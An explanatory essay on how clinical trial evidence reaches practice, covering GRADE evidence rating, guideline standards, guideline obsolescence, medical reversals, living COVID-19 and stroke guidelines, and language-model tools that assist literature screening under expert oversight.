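The interviewees gave practical reasons for the slow change in stroke feeding. FOOD had shown that nasal tubes were better, but patients tended to pull them out, and many nurses considered it unethical to restrain patients. Staff became more confident after a 2007 study supported some forms of restraint, and national stroke guidelines recommended nasal tubes in 2008.

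Surgeons who treated acid reflux said they depended on general practitioners to refer patients, and general practitioners considered the medicines cheap and good enough. NICE's guideline recommended surgery only for people who did not want to stay on medication. Health service managers had listed the varicose vein operation as a low priority, and manufacturers were selling hospitals equipment for newer treatments. A Danish trial then favoured radiofrequency treatment, which neither British trial had included.

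For all three trials that doctors did not follow, and for stroke feeding, where the response was delayed, interviewees pointed to evidence from outside the trial. Schmidtke and colleagues found no other consistent pattern. Cost, for instance, was a barrier for the three trials that doctors did not follow, but also for one that they did. The researchers conclude that the health service weighs the whole body of evidence and no longer systematically fails to respond to it.

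That is a generous conclusion to draw from six trials. The interviewees were explaining graphs of events that had happened up to 20 years earlier, and people asked to explain a decision can usually find a respectable reason for it. The team could not interview any of REFLUX's authors.

Two of the three successes are also less clear than they look. From 2013/14 the health service paid hospitals more for knee replacements recorded as including resurfacing, so part of the steep rise in the hospital records may reflect a change in how hospitals recorded operations. The separate national joint registry shows a much gentler rise, from 33 percent in 2007 to 39 percent in 2019.

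Schmidtke and colleagues write that practice in artery repair closely tracked the evidence, but they estimate that growth in repair from the inside slowed in 2008, two years before the eight-year results showed no difference in deaths. The later decline fits their claim better, because it began in 2016, when the 15-year results showed that more patients died in the long run after repair from the inside. Surgeons had quickly adopted the procedure based on 30-day results that turned out to be incomplete.

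An earlier study by some of the same researchers covered three trials on broken bones. For wrist and shoulder fractures, doctors began using the better option more often before the trials were published. For ankle fractures, surgery stayed common even though the trial favoured a plaster cast. Funders may choose to test an operation because surgeons already doubt it, in which case that doubt leads to both the trial and the change in practice.

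### Why dexamethasone was fast

Almost every circumstance favoured the adoption of dexamethasone. The drug was cheap, in stock, easy to give and familiar to doctors. The trial was large, and its main outcome was death, which is hard to dispute. A national health service could send one instruction to every hospital. The country was in an emergency, and no other treatment had been proven to reduce deaths.

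Because all of this was true at once, the British figures can't show which conditions mattered. The drug might have spread just as fast without the national health service, or far more slowly without the emergency. Other cases had some of the conditions but not others:

| Case | Cheap and familiar | Large trial with a clear result | National health service | Emergency | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
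| Dexamethasone, Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | About half of patients on oxygen almost at once |
| Hydroxychloroquine, US | Yes | No | No | Yes | Almost half of inpatients by March 2020 |
| Remdesivir, US | No | Mixed results | No | Yes | About 45% of inpatients after seven months |
| Nasal feeding tubes, England | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Use of the alternative began to fall after eight years |

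The spread of hydroxychloroquine shows that a drug can catch on quickly without a good trial. Stroke wards in the same national health service took eight years to begin changing tubes, so having such a service does not guarantee speed. It also does not seem to be necessary, since Glasziou and colleagues report that steroid use among patients on oxygen also rose rapidly across 720 sites in 49 countries after the RECOVERY announcement, from 25–30 percent early in the pandemic to about 70 percent by May 2021.

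The emergency and doctors' familiarity with dexamethasone look more important, but the comparison with remdesivir can't confirm this. Remdesivir, an antiviral, was new and at first so scarce that UPMC allocated it by lottery. One trial found that it sped up recovery, and a larger one, in October 2020, found no effect on deaths, yet American use kept rising. Remdesivir differed from dexamethasone in price, supply and strength of evidence, and any of these could explain why its use started more slowly.

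Separating the causes would take an experiment. UPMC could have introduced the built-in prescribing rules at 11 of its 22 hospitals, chosen at random, and sent the other 11 only an email. The difference in prescribing would have shown what the rules added. But UPMC had good reason not to wait during a pandemic, and it switched on each change at every hospital on the same day.

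## How clinical guidelines are made and how evidence is graded

When the dexamethasone result came out, British doctors could act on a press announcement and a government alert. For most treatments, they rely on a clinical practice guideline, which a panel writes by following a set procedure that often takes years. The procedure is meant partly to stop experts from simply recommending what they already believe, as some did in the heart-attack textbooks that Antman and colleagues examined.

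### From a question to a recommendation

The body that commissions a guideline first sets its scope, meaning the disease, patients and decisions it will cover. The panel then turns each decision into a question with four parts, known as PICO: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For a tablet meant to prevent wound infections, the panel might ask whether adults having abdominal surgery (population) who take the tablet the evening before (intervention) get fewer wound infections within 30 days (outcome) than adults who take nothing (comparison). With a vaguer question, such as how to prevent infection after surgery, the reviewers would not know which studies to include.

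The reviewers search for every study that fits the question, pool the results where they can, and rate how certain the evidence is for each outcome, including harms. The panel then meets to discuss the review and agree on a recommendation. Procedures for settling disagreements vary. The panel for *EHS Guidelines on the Management of Primary Ventral and Incisional Hernias*, which covers emergency cases, voted anonymously online after its meeting. When members couldn't all agree, they accepted a majority of more than 70 percent. Outside advisers joined the discussion but took no part in the judgements.

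The panel then sends a draft to people who did not help write it, answers their comments, and publishes the guideline with a date for its next review, since new trials can make a recommendation out of date.

Wyer, Gabbay and Suh (2024), in *Why all clinical guideline recommendations are ‘Conditional’*, allow two years for the systematic review and two more for the guideline. Adding four to seven years to plan and run the trial brings the total to 8 to 11 years. The German cancer panels that Borchert and colleagues studied turned published phase III trials into recommendations more quickly.

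Software may shorten the review. Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers, wrote in *GRADE Meets AI* (January 2026) that his group was building an AI tool to rate the certainty of evidence. People would still have to specify the question and the smallest benefit that patients would consider important, and he judged that weighing values, costs and fairness was still beyond AI. That may change as models improve, but somebody still has to decide how much a benefit is worth to patients.

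### Standards for a trustworthy guideline

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, published eight standards for guidelines in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*.

| Standard | What the guideline group should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish how it works and who pays for it |
| Conflicts of interest | Declare them, limit them and keep funders out |
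| Membership | Include clinicians, experts in research methods, and patients or their representatives |
| Systematic reviews | Use reviews that meet the Institute's separate standards for them |
| Evidence and strength | Explain the reasoning, and rate both the evidence and the strength of each recommendation |
| Wording | State exactly what to do and in which circumstances |
| External review | Get comments from all interested groups and record the response to each |
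| Updating | Give a date for the next review, watch for new studies, and revise when they could change a recommendation |

The rules on conflicts of interest apply before the guideline group first meets. Candidates declare all their relevant commercial, intellectual and institutional interests in writing. A surgeon, for example, has to declare that he earns much of his income from the operation under review. Those who join explain to the other members how each conflict might influence their judgement. They also sell investments that the guideline could affect, and give up marketing work and seats on company advisory boards.

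Ideally no member has a conflict of interest, but the Institute accepted that some panels need specialists who have one. It required that conflicted members be a minority and that the chair have no conflict. Funders should have no role in writing the guideline.

Researchers often use a checklist called AGREE II to judge how well a panel followed this kind of procedure. Assessors score 23 items from 1 to 7, in six groups: scope and purpose, involvement of the people affected, rigour of development, clarity, ease of application, and editorial independence. The scores reflect how a panel worked and what it reported, so a panel can score well and still give bad advice if the trials it relied on were misleading.

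*Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* compares heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024 on the eight AGREE II items about rigour, which give a total from 8 to 56. American guidelines averaged 36.2 and European ones 24.0, or about 59 and 33 percent on AGREE II's usual percentage scale, which sets the lowest possible total at zero. The largest differences were in how systematically the panels searched for studies, whether they set rules in advance for choosing them, and whether they formally assessed the studies' weaknesses. American scores improved until 2018, then fell and levelled off.

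### How GRADE rates the evidence

Guideline bodies once used many different grading systems, so the same evidence could get an "A" from one and a "2" from another. An informal group began work on a common system, GRADE, in 2000. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it. Guidance on GRADE became scattered over many papers, so in 2025 Guyatt and other developers published a shorter version, Core GRADE, in a *BMJ* series. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025) introduces it as a concise account of what users need.

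GRADE rates a body of evidence, not a single study, and does so separately for each outcome, because the same trials may be convincing about deaths and weak on side effects. There are four levels, which a European panel defined in its protocol, *The European Multidisciplinary Evidence‐Based Guideline on Pancreatic Cancer*, roughly as follows:

| Certainty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate |
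| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating. Non-randomised studies compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who did not. Their evidence starts with a low rating because the two groups may have differed from the outset, and statistical adjustment can't fully correct for differences nobody measured.

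Raters then consider five reasons to lower the level, usually by one step each and sometimes by two.

**Risk of bias** means that flaws in how researchers ran the studies may have distorted the results. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, tell users to class each study as low or high risk, and usually to lower the rating if high-risk studies carry most of the statistical weight in the pooled result. They suggest a threshold between 55 and 65 percent. One review found that steroids for pneumonia shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day in three low-risk trials with 1,288 patients, and by 4.4 days in six high-risk trials with 359 patients. The reviewers used only the three low-risk trials and did not lower the rating.

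**Imprecision** means that the studies were too small to give a firm estimate. Raters look at the 95 percent confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review in which steroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If the smallest benefit that matters to patients is 10 fewer deaths per 1,000, raters lower the rating because part of the interval falls below 10. If 5 fewer deaths is enough, they leave the rating unchanged because the whole interval is above 5.

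**Inconsistency** means that the studies disagree and nobody can explain why. Researchers might explain the disagreement by saying that the drug works better in older people, but they can nearly always find some such pattern after the fact. *Core GRADE 3* (2025) therefore recommends checking whether they predicted the pattern and its direction, and whether it appears within individual trials or only when trials are compared with each other.

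*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) covers **indirectness**, a mismatch between the studies and any part of the PICO question. The patients may have been younger than those the panel is advising on, or the trial may have measured blood pressure when the panel cares about strokes.

**Publication bias** arises when researchers or companies leave disappointing studies unpublished. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA, the agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they had been positive. Reviewers usually can't see what is missing, so Guyatt and colleagues advise them to suspect publication bias when all the studies are small and industry paid for most of them.

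Raters can raise the rating of non-randomised evidence for three reasons, the first of which is a large effect. If a treatment more than doubles or halves a risk, they consider going up one level, and for a fivefold change they consider two, because hidden differences between groups are unlikely to produce effects that large. The odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which would justify going up one level.

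The second is a dose-response pattern, in which more of the treatment brings more of the effect. This pattern can mislead, as when several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. Heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and the smoking was the cause.

The third reason applies when any remaining bias would have worked against the result. If doctors gave a drug to their sickest patients and those patients still did better than the others, the true benefit is probably larger than it looks. The GRADE Working Group still lists this reason, but Core GRADE omits it.

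### From certainty to a recommendation

A panel that is certain about a treatment's effect may still not want to recommend the treatment to everybody. Suppose large trials prove that a drug prevents two strokes a year in every 1,000 patients but makes half of them feel sick. Many sensible patients would refuse the drug.

GRADE deals with this by giving each recommendation a separate strength. A strong recommendation means that nearly all informed patients would choose the treatment, and a conditional one (sometimes called "weak") means that a good number would not. To choose between them, the panel fills in a form called the evidence-to-decision framework, recording its judgement on each criterion and the evidence behind it. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) lists the primary criteria as the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values. Cost, feasibility,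 acceptability and fairness are secondary, and matter most when a panel is advising a whole health system.

The strength of a recommendation therefore depends partly on the certainty of the evidence. Core GRADE reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline software, refers to five such situations, in which a panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved its recommendation wrong. In one, patients may die without treatment and the treatment does little harm. In another, the panel recommends strongly against something that might cause a catastrophe.

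Certainty and values are less separate than they look on the form. In the pneumonia example, the certainty rating depended on whether 5 or 10 deaths per 1,000 counted as important, which is a value judgement. Core GRADE lets raters avoid this by rating only whether there is any effect, but patients then learn less from the rating.

### Steroids for COVID-19, from trials to recommendation

For example, the panel for WHO's *Corticosteroids for COVID-19* (2020), the guideline that followed the RECOVERY trial, asked whether patients with COVID-19 (population) who received steroids (intervention) were less likely to die within 28 days (main outcome) than those who received usual care (comparison). For critically ill patients, most of them on ventilators, the evidence on deaths came from a pooled analysis of seven trials, and for everyone else it came from RECOVERY.

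| Patients | Trials (patients) | Relative risk of death with steroids | Deaths per 1,000 without steroids | Change with steroids (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 7 (1,703) | 0.79 | 415 | 87 fewer (124 to 41 fewer) | Moderate |
| Severe | 1 (3,883) | 0.80 | 334 | 67 fewer (100 to 27 fewer) | Moderate |
| Not severe | 1 (1,535) | 1.22 | 176 | 39 more (12 fewer to 107 more) | Low |

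The panel calculated the absolute numbers by multiplying the relative risk by an estimate of how many patients would die without the drug. For severe cases, the estimate was 334 deaths without the drug, which gives 267 deaths with it (334 × 0.80), or 67 fewer. If the estimate differs from the death rate in the trial, the absolute benefit also differs, even though the relative effect is the same.

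The evidence was initially rated high because the trials were randomised. The panel lowered the rating to moderate for the two sicker groups because doctors and patients knew who was receiving steroids. Doctors who know this can't misjudge whether a patient has died, but they might treat patients on steroids differently in other ways. Guyatt and colleagues later advised lowering a rating for this reason only when there are other effective treatments that doctors might give unevenly. Almost no such treatments existed for COVID-19 in mid-2020, so another panel could reasonably have left the rating at high.

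For patients who were not severely ill, the interval was also wide, from a small benefit to serious harm, and the certainty was low. The panel found the difference between sicker and less sick patients credible enough to justify two separate recommendations. Much of the evidence on side effects was indirect because it came from steroid trials in other illnesses. In those trials, steroids caused high blood sugar in about 46 more patients per 1,000.

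The panel made a strong recommendation to give steroids to severe and critical patients, and a conditional recommendation against giving them to other patients. The first recommendation was strong because nearly all severe and critical patients would accept a risk of high blood sugar for a better chance of survival, and because dexamethasone was cheap, easy to give and available almost everywhere. If the drug had been scarce and expensive, the certainty ratings would have stayed the same, but the panel might have hesitated to make a strong recommendation.

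### Whether raters agree

For GRADE to be useful as a common system, different people should reach the same rating from the same evidence. Mustafa and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*, had 25 people rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability rose from about 0.3 to about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the raters were members of the GRADE group and students of research methods, who had all done training exercises first. Several of the researchers had also helped to develop GRADE.

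In practice, agreement between people grading evidence can vary considerably even within one team. For *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a review of reviews, one researcher rated evidence alongside each of three colleagues. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three pairs scored 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

Some disagreement is unavoidable because GRADE leaves so much to judgement. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that classed a trial as at high risk of bias if it failed a single checklist item, another that required two failures out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight. They consider a threshold above two questionable. They also concede that nobody knows, or is likely to find out, how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

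The developers don't see judgement as a defect. On Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of answers to users' questions, a reviewer asks about a single small trial with very few events that GRADE seemed to rate too highly. *Core GRADE* replies that a rating higher than an informed person's overall impression means the reviewer has misapplied GRADE, and suggests lowering the rating by two or even three levels for imprecision to reach the right answer. This stops people from following the rules to a silly conclusion, but it also lets a panel decide on the rating first and find the reasons afterwards. The written reasons at least let outsiders see what the panel did and object to it.

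### What recommendations rest on

Several teams have counted how many recommendations rest on good evidence. Cardiology is a favourable field for such a count because heart disease is common and companies have paid for many large trials. Its main societies grade evidence with their own letters instead of GRADE. Level A means several randomised trials or a pooled analysis of them, level B means a single randomised trial or large non-randomised studies, and level C means expert opinion or small studies.

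*Scientific Evidence Underlying the ACC/AHA Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Tricoci et al., 2009) counted the levels of evidence in American cardiology guidelines. *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association and European Society of Cardiology Guidelines, 2008-2018* (Fanaroff et al., 2019) repeated the count ten years later and added European guidelines. *Assessing the efficacy of the ESC 2025 guidelines* covers a single European guideline, on heart disease in pregnancy.

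| Count | Recommendations | Level A | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricoci and colleagues, American | 2,711 | 12% | 46% |
| Fanaroff and colleagues, American | 2,930 | 8.5% | 41.5% |
| Fanaroff and colleagues, European | 3,399 | 14% | 55% |
| *Assessing the efficacy of the ESC 2025 guidelines* | 208 | 0.5% | 89% |

A decade of further trials had not increased the share of recommendations at level A. The figures for expert opinion were broadly similar in the comparison of American and European guidelines from 2013 to 2024, at just over a third of American recommendations and about half of European ones.

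Panels also made many strong recommendations that they could not support with trials. Tricoci and colleagues found that only 245 of the 1,305 recommendations in the strongest class, which covers what doctors should do, had level A evidence.

These percentages make guidelines look worse than they are in one respect, because some advice, such as telling surgeons to take a medical history, doesn't need a randomised trial. A panel can also lower its share of level A recommendations by giving more advice on minor matters. But the percentages can make guidelines look better than they are too. For example, *Assessing the Evidence Behind Guidelines in Cardiothoracic Surgery* covers 717 recommendations in 24 guidelines, but excludes seven other guidelines because they relied on expert opinion.

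WHO uses GRADE, so researchers can check whether its panels follow the advice to keep strong recommendations for strong evidence. Alexander and colleagues examined 43 WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 in *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence in effect estimates* (2014). The guidelines contained 456 recommendations, of which 289 were strong. Of those 289, 160 (55 percent) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

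Some of the 160 may fall under the five exceptions, but exceptions should not make up more than half the total. A panel may call a recommendation strong because it fears that health ministries will ignore a conditional one, or because it doesn't want to sound doubtful about a treatment that has been standard for decades. A minister who sees only the word "strong" can't tell whether the recommendation is based on good trials or on the panel's confidence.

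Almost two-thirds of WHO's recommendations were strong, which is hard to reconcile with Wyer and colleagues' claim that strong recommendations have become rare. However, the WHO guidelines are more than a decade old and come from one organisation. Wyer and colleagues' further claim, that a strong recommendation is now likely to have weak evidence behind it, is better supported.

### The objection over non-randomised evidence

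Critics object that GRADE undervalues studies without randomisation. For many questions in surgery, public health and rare diseases, a randomised trial would be unethical, too slow or impossible, so the evidence starts with a low rating and usually stays there. Wyer and colleagues report that when guideline bodies switched to GRADE, ratings often fell although the evidence had not changed. They want panels to rely more on the best evidence available in time and to say plainly that the advice is provisional.

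Guyatt and colleagues defend the low starting rating for observational studies by arguing that treated and untreated patients can still differ after any statistical adjustment. They add that a large effect can raise the rating to moderate or high. Some treatments, such as insulin for a diabetic emergency or adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction, never needed a formal study because patients had nearly always died or done very badly without them.

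Guyatt and colleagues make a further exception for harms that almost never occur without the treatment or procedure. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and perforation in 0.85 per 1,000. The study had no comparison group, but they consider its evidence as good as a rigorous trial's because such injuries hardly ever happen to people who have not had a colonoscopy.

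Raters may also use a newer tool, ROBINS-I, to assess hidden differences between groups in each study instead of assuming them at the start. Guyatt and colleagues expect both approaches to give the same rating, and note that many teams find ROBINS-I slow and use it incorrectly.

The reply works for dramatic effects and direct injuries, but it helps little with a treatment that cuts deaths by about a fifth, as steroids did for severe COVID-19. If no trial had been possible and ten careful non-randomised studies had found that same benefit, the effect would have been too small to raise the rating, and the evidence would probably have stayed at low. That caution is partly justified, since hydroxychloroquine also looked promising before randomised trials tested it. But in fields where nobody can run the trial, a panel has to choose between a conditional recommendation and a strong one that goes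 against GRADE's advice.

*Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a reader's letter in The BMJ responding to the Core GRADE series, makes the opposite complaint, that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed clinical studies instead of examining the trials rigorously. The antidepressant trials show how that could happen. A rater who saw only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive and all eligible for a starting rating of high. The rater would have had to suspect that other trials existed, without being able to read the 23 missing from the journals.

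## How long recommendations stay correct and what continuous updating achieves

A guideline panel can grade only the trials it finds before its search ends. Doctors may then follow the guideline for years while new trials come out, some of which may contradict it. Researchers have studied this problem by checking old guidelines against newer evidence and by counting trials in which an accepted treatment fails.

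### How quickly guidelines go out of date

Shekelle and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, checked 17 guidelines from an American government agency that were still in circulation. They wrote criteria for when a guideline needs updating and surveyed the 170 members of the original panels, 71 percent of whom replied. They also searched the literature up to March 2000 and found 173 relevant articles and 159 newer guidelines on the same topics.

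Seven of the 17 guidelines needed a major update and six a minor one. Three were still valid, and the team could reach no conclusion about the last. Using time-to-event analysis, the researchers estimated that 90 percent of guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years and that half were out of date after 5.8 years. They advised reassessing every guideline after three years. British guidelines seem to last about as long. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier analysis of NICE guidelines that found a median life of 60 months.

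If a panel reassesses a guideline after three years and takes two more to rewrite it, nearly half of such guidelines will be out of date by the time the new edition appears. However, this estimate comes from a small sample of 17 guidelines from one agency, and it relies partly on the judgments of the people who had written them. A guideline with 100 recommendations may also need an update because only a few of them are out of date.

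Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) therefore followed individual recommendations. They took 11 American cardiology guidelines published between 1998 and 2007, listed all 619 recommendations in the strongest class, and had four reviewers look for each one in the next edition. The new editions kept 495 (80 percent), weakened or reversed 57 (9 percent) and left out 67 (11 percent).

| Evidence behind the recommendation | Kept in the next edition |
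|---|---|
| Several randomised trials | 90.5% |
| One randomised trial, or observational data | 81.0% |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% |

After adjustment for differences between guidelines, recommendations based only on opinion had about three times the odds of being dropped as those supported by several trials. The share of recommendations kept ranged from 15 to 94 percent across guidelines, but the guideline with the lowest share had very few recommendations in the strongest class.

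The 80 percent figure is the share of recommendations that panels kept, which may differ from the share that were correct. A panel may keep a recommendation only because nobody has tested it again, or drop one because it has become too obvious to mention. Penn Today, a news site of the researchers' university, reported that new studies were seldom the reason for a weaker recommendation. Many of the changes may have come from experts reading the same studies differently.

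### Medical reversals

A medical reversal occurs when better studies find that an established practice is no better, or is worse, than what it replaced. For example, national stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. A trial then assigned about 2,500 stroke patients to wear them or go without. Clots formed in 10 percent of patients with stockings and 10.5 percent of those without, and adverse events were four times as common with stockings.

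Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, looked for such cases in all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 examined a medical practice, and 363 of those tested an established one. The results went against the practice in 146 articles (40 percent) and supported it in 138 (38 percent). The other 79 were inconclusive.

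The 40 percent figure applies only to practices that somebody chose to retest and whose results a leading journal chose to publish. Researchers tend to test what they already doubt, and editors may prefer surprising results. The health care consultancy Advisory Board (2013) nevertheless reported the figure as evidence that about 40 percent of current medical practices may be ineffective.

Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices. They have doubts about 100 of them, and half of those don't work. They trust the other 900, but 5 percent of those don't work either. In total, 95 practices, or 9.5 percent, don't work. If researchers test 80 of the doubtful practices and 20 of the trusted ones, they can expect 40 failures in the first group and one in the second. They would report a reversal rate of 41 percent, more than four times the true rate.

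The choice of what to test can also hide failures. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found that industry alone had funded only 9 percent of the trials that led to reversals, although it funded 35 to 49 percent of registered trials. A company has little reason to test a product that already sells well. Nobody knows whether the reversal rate would be higher or lower among practices that have not been retested than among those that have.

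Herrera-Perez and colleagues examined 3,017 randomised trials published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Two reviewers independently classified each trial. They found 415 apparent reversals and dropped 19 that a systematic review contradicted, leaving 396. A third study, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, covers cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

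| Study | Reversals | Share of all studies of a medical practice | Share of studies that tested an established practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 11% of 1,344 | 40% of 363 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13% of 3,017 | 24% of 1,644 |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 64 | 4% of 1,542 | 13% of 495 |

The rate therefore depends heavily on which journals researchers read and which total they divide by. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 cases, but the rest had an inconclusive review or none. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established even if few doctors used it, and as reversed if the trial did not show a statistically significant benefit.

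Some trials on their list were too small or too imprecise to settle the question. The trial that overturned the use of the sleeping pill zopiclone had 46 participants in three groups. In a trial of yearly mammograms from around age 40, deaths from breast cancer were 17 percent lower with screening, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 34 percent lower to 4 percent higher. That result is compatible with a useful benefit, so it is weak evidence that mammograms at that age don't work.

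### How a living guideline works

A living guideline is meant to shorten the period in which doctors follow outdated advice. Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024), in *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, describe it as ordinary guideline work, except that staff search for new studies continuously instead of once every few years, and the panel updates individual recommendations without waiting to revise the whole document.

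NICE maintained its COVID-19 guidelines in this way. Staff searched for new evidence every week and checked once a month whether ongoing trials had reported. They had a list of triggers that could lead to a change, such as a relevant new study, a safety warning about a drug, a new government policy, or data showing that the disease had changed. If the team decided that a trigger mattered, they could convene experts from a standing panel instead of recruiting a new one.

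The trigger for an update must not be too sensitive. The Australian COVID-19 guideline group at first added every new study immediately, because there were so few. As studies multiplied, staff questioned whether it was worth assessing small or poor ones that would clearly not change the advice, and some suggested a "holding bay" for them. In *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19*, Turner, Elliott and colleagues (2022) suggest adding a study only if it is likely to change the direction, clinical importance or certainty of an effect.

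Panels also have a statistical reason not to change their advice too quickly. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and reviewers pool the results again after each of five equal batches of patients. A single test at the usual 5 percent threshold has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm across the five tests is about 14 percent. A panel that changed its advice at the first significant result would therefore recommend useless treatments more often than a panel that waited.

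A living guideline also needs a rule for when to stop updating. Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) set one for their own living review in *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI*. After a year, they would consider ending updates if the evidence had become conclusive, the question no longer mattered for decisions, no new eligible studies had appeared, or the money had run out.

### Speed and workload

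The Australian group was probably the fastest. It started on 23 March 2020 and published its first ten recommendations, mostly based on expert consensus, two weeks later. It then issued weekly updates, 20 in just over five months. *Care for adults with COVID‐19*, the group's own account of the guideline, explains that the group could publish a change within days of a major study. By comparison, WHO's steroid recommendation, the first in its own living guideline on COVID-19 drugs, came 11 weeks after the RECOVERY announcement.

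This speed took a lot of labour. By late August 2020 the Australian group had the equivalent of 11 full-time staff, seven panels and more than 200 contributors, many of them volunteer clinicians. They had screened 4,091 references and held 89 panel meetings to produce 66 recommendations. The group averaged about ten paid staff over 22 weeks, so each recommendation took a little over three weeks of one paid worker's time, not counting the volunteers' time.

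Turner and colleagues report that some staff were still working until midnight five months in, and others had to return to their old jobs when their secondments ended. Several people doubted that every panel needed to meet every week, and the group later let some meet less often. The search was manageable. According to *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance*, one information specialist could screen the records by hand because the guideline dealt mainly with treatments and the search could concentrate on randomised trials.

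NICE took longer to make each change. McFarlane and colleagues, who work there, followed 1,182 recommendations in 26 COVID-19 guidelines until August 2022. On average, NICE published an update 29 days after its surveillance identified the need for one. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, but the median for recommendations on drugs was 335 days.

The 739 days don't measure how fast evidence ages. More than half of the recommendations concerned how to run services during the pandemic, and NICE withdrew many of these when they were no longer needed. In addition, 1,074 of the 1,182 recommendations were based on the committee's consensus. The 58 treatment recommendations supported by quantitative studies are the most comparable with advice in a fast-moving research field, and they lasted a median of only 205 days.

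Outside the pandemic, Australia's Stroke Foundation has kept more than 300 stroke recommendations up to date with monthly searches. Wiles and colleagues surveyed the people who write them, and 23 of the 41 who answered the question said continuous updating had increased their workload. Four said it had fallen because each update was smaller. Some respondents worried about funding.

### Whether patients do better

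None of these evaluations measured whether patients lived longer or recovered sooner because a guideline was continuously updated, and none calculated what it cost. One member of the Australian COVID-19 group asked the evaluators whether people were using the guideline.

The evaluation of the living stroke guideline comes closest to an answer. Of the users who replied to its survey, 69 percent trusted the living guideline more than the older versions, and 66 percent were more likely to follow it. But only 178 of the 18,240 people on the mailing list answered any of the survey, and they were probably the keenest. The number of visitors to the guideline's website more than tripled between 2016 and 2020, but the Foundation also published a new edition in 2017, and there are no figures for how much an ordinary new edition increases traffic.

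UPMC's guideline went through 45 versions but had no comparison group, so its experience can't answer the question either. A fair test could randomly assign half of a guideline's topics to continuous updating and leave the rest on the usual cycle, then compare patients' treatment and outcomes. It would need many topics, because most recommendations don't change in any given year.

### Speeding up the work with language models

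Most of the work in updating a guideline is reading. Reviewers search broadly to find as many of the relevant studies as possible (high recall), even if many of the results are irrelevant (low precision). For one update of the German guideline on oesophageal cancer, they screened 3,147 references and kept 81.

The search tool that Borchert and colleagues built for German cancer guidelines makes the opposite trade-off. It uses small language models to identify the patients and treatments in trial reports, then checks whether the guideline already mentions those treatments. A panel could use it for alerts between full reviews. The researchers compared its results with the randomised trials that experts had judged relevant in two guideline updates, 35 trials for oesophageal cancer and 40 for Hodgkin lymphoma.

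| Guideline | Filter | Trials retrieved | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophageal cancer | Phase III or later, adults | 55 | 36% | 57% |
| Oesophageal cancer | Also a significant result and a treatment already in the guideline | 31 | 45% | 40% |
| Hodgkin lymphoma | Phase III or later, adults | 25 | 92% | 57% |
| Hodgkin lymphoma | Also a significant result | 10 | 100% | 25% |

With the strictest filter for Hodgkin lymphoma, every trial the tool retrieved was relevant, but it missed three in four of the relevant trials. That is acceptable for an alert if a full search follows. However, filtering for significant results removes the trials that show a recommended treatment doesn't work, which are the ones that lead to reversals.

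The tool also retrieved trials that the reviewers' own searches had not found. Experts judged nine of 15 of these trials potentially relevant for oesophageal cancer. The reviewers had missed six of the nine because their search terms did not include the drug's name.

Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) went further in *GUIDE* and automated most of the process. In their system, several AI agents draft the PICO question, search the literature, screen studies, extract data, rate the evidence with GRADE and propose a recommendation. Two agents do many of the tasks in parallel, and a third calls in a human expert when the two disagree. Experts also check the question and the ratings, and make the final decision.

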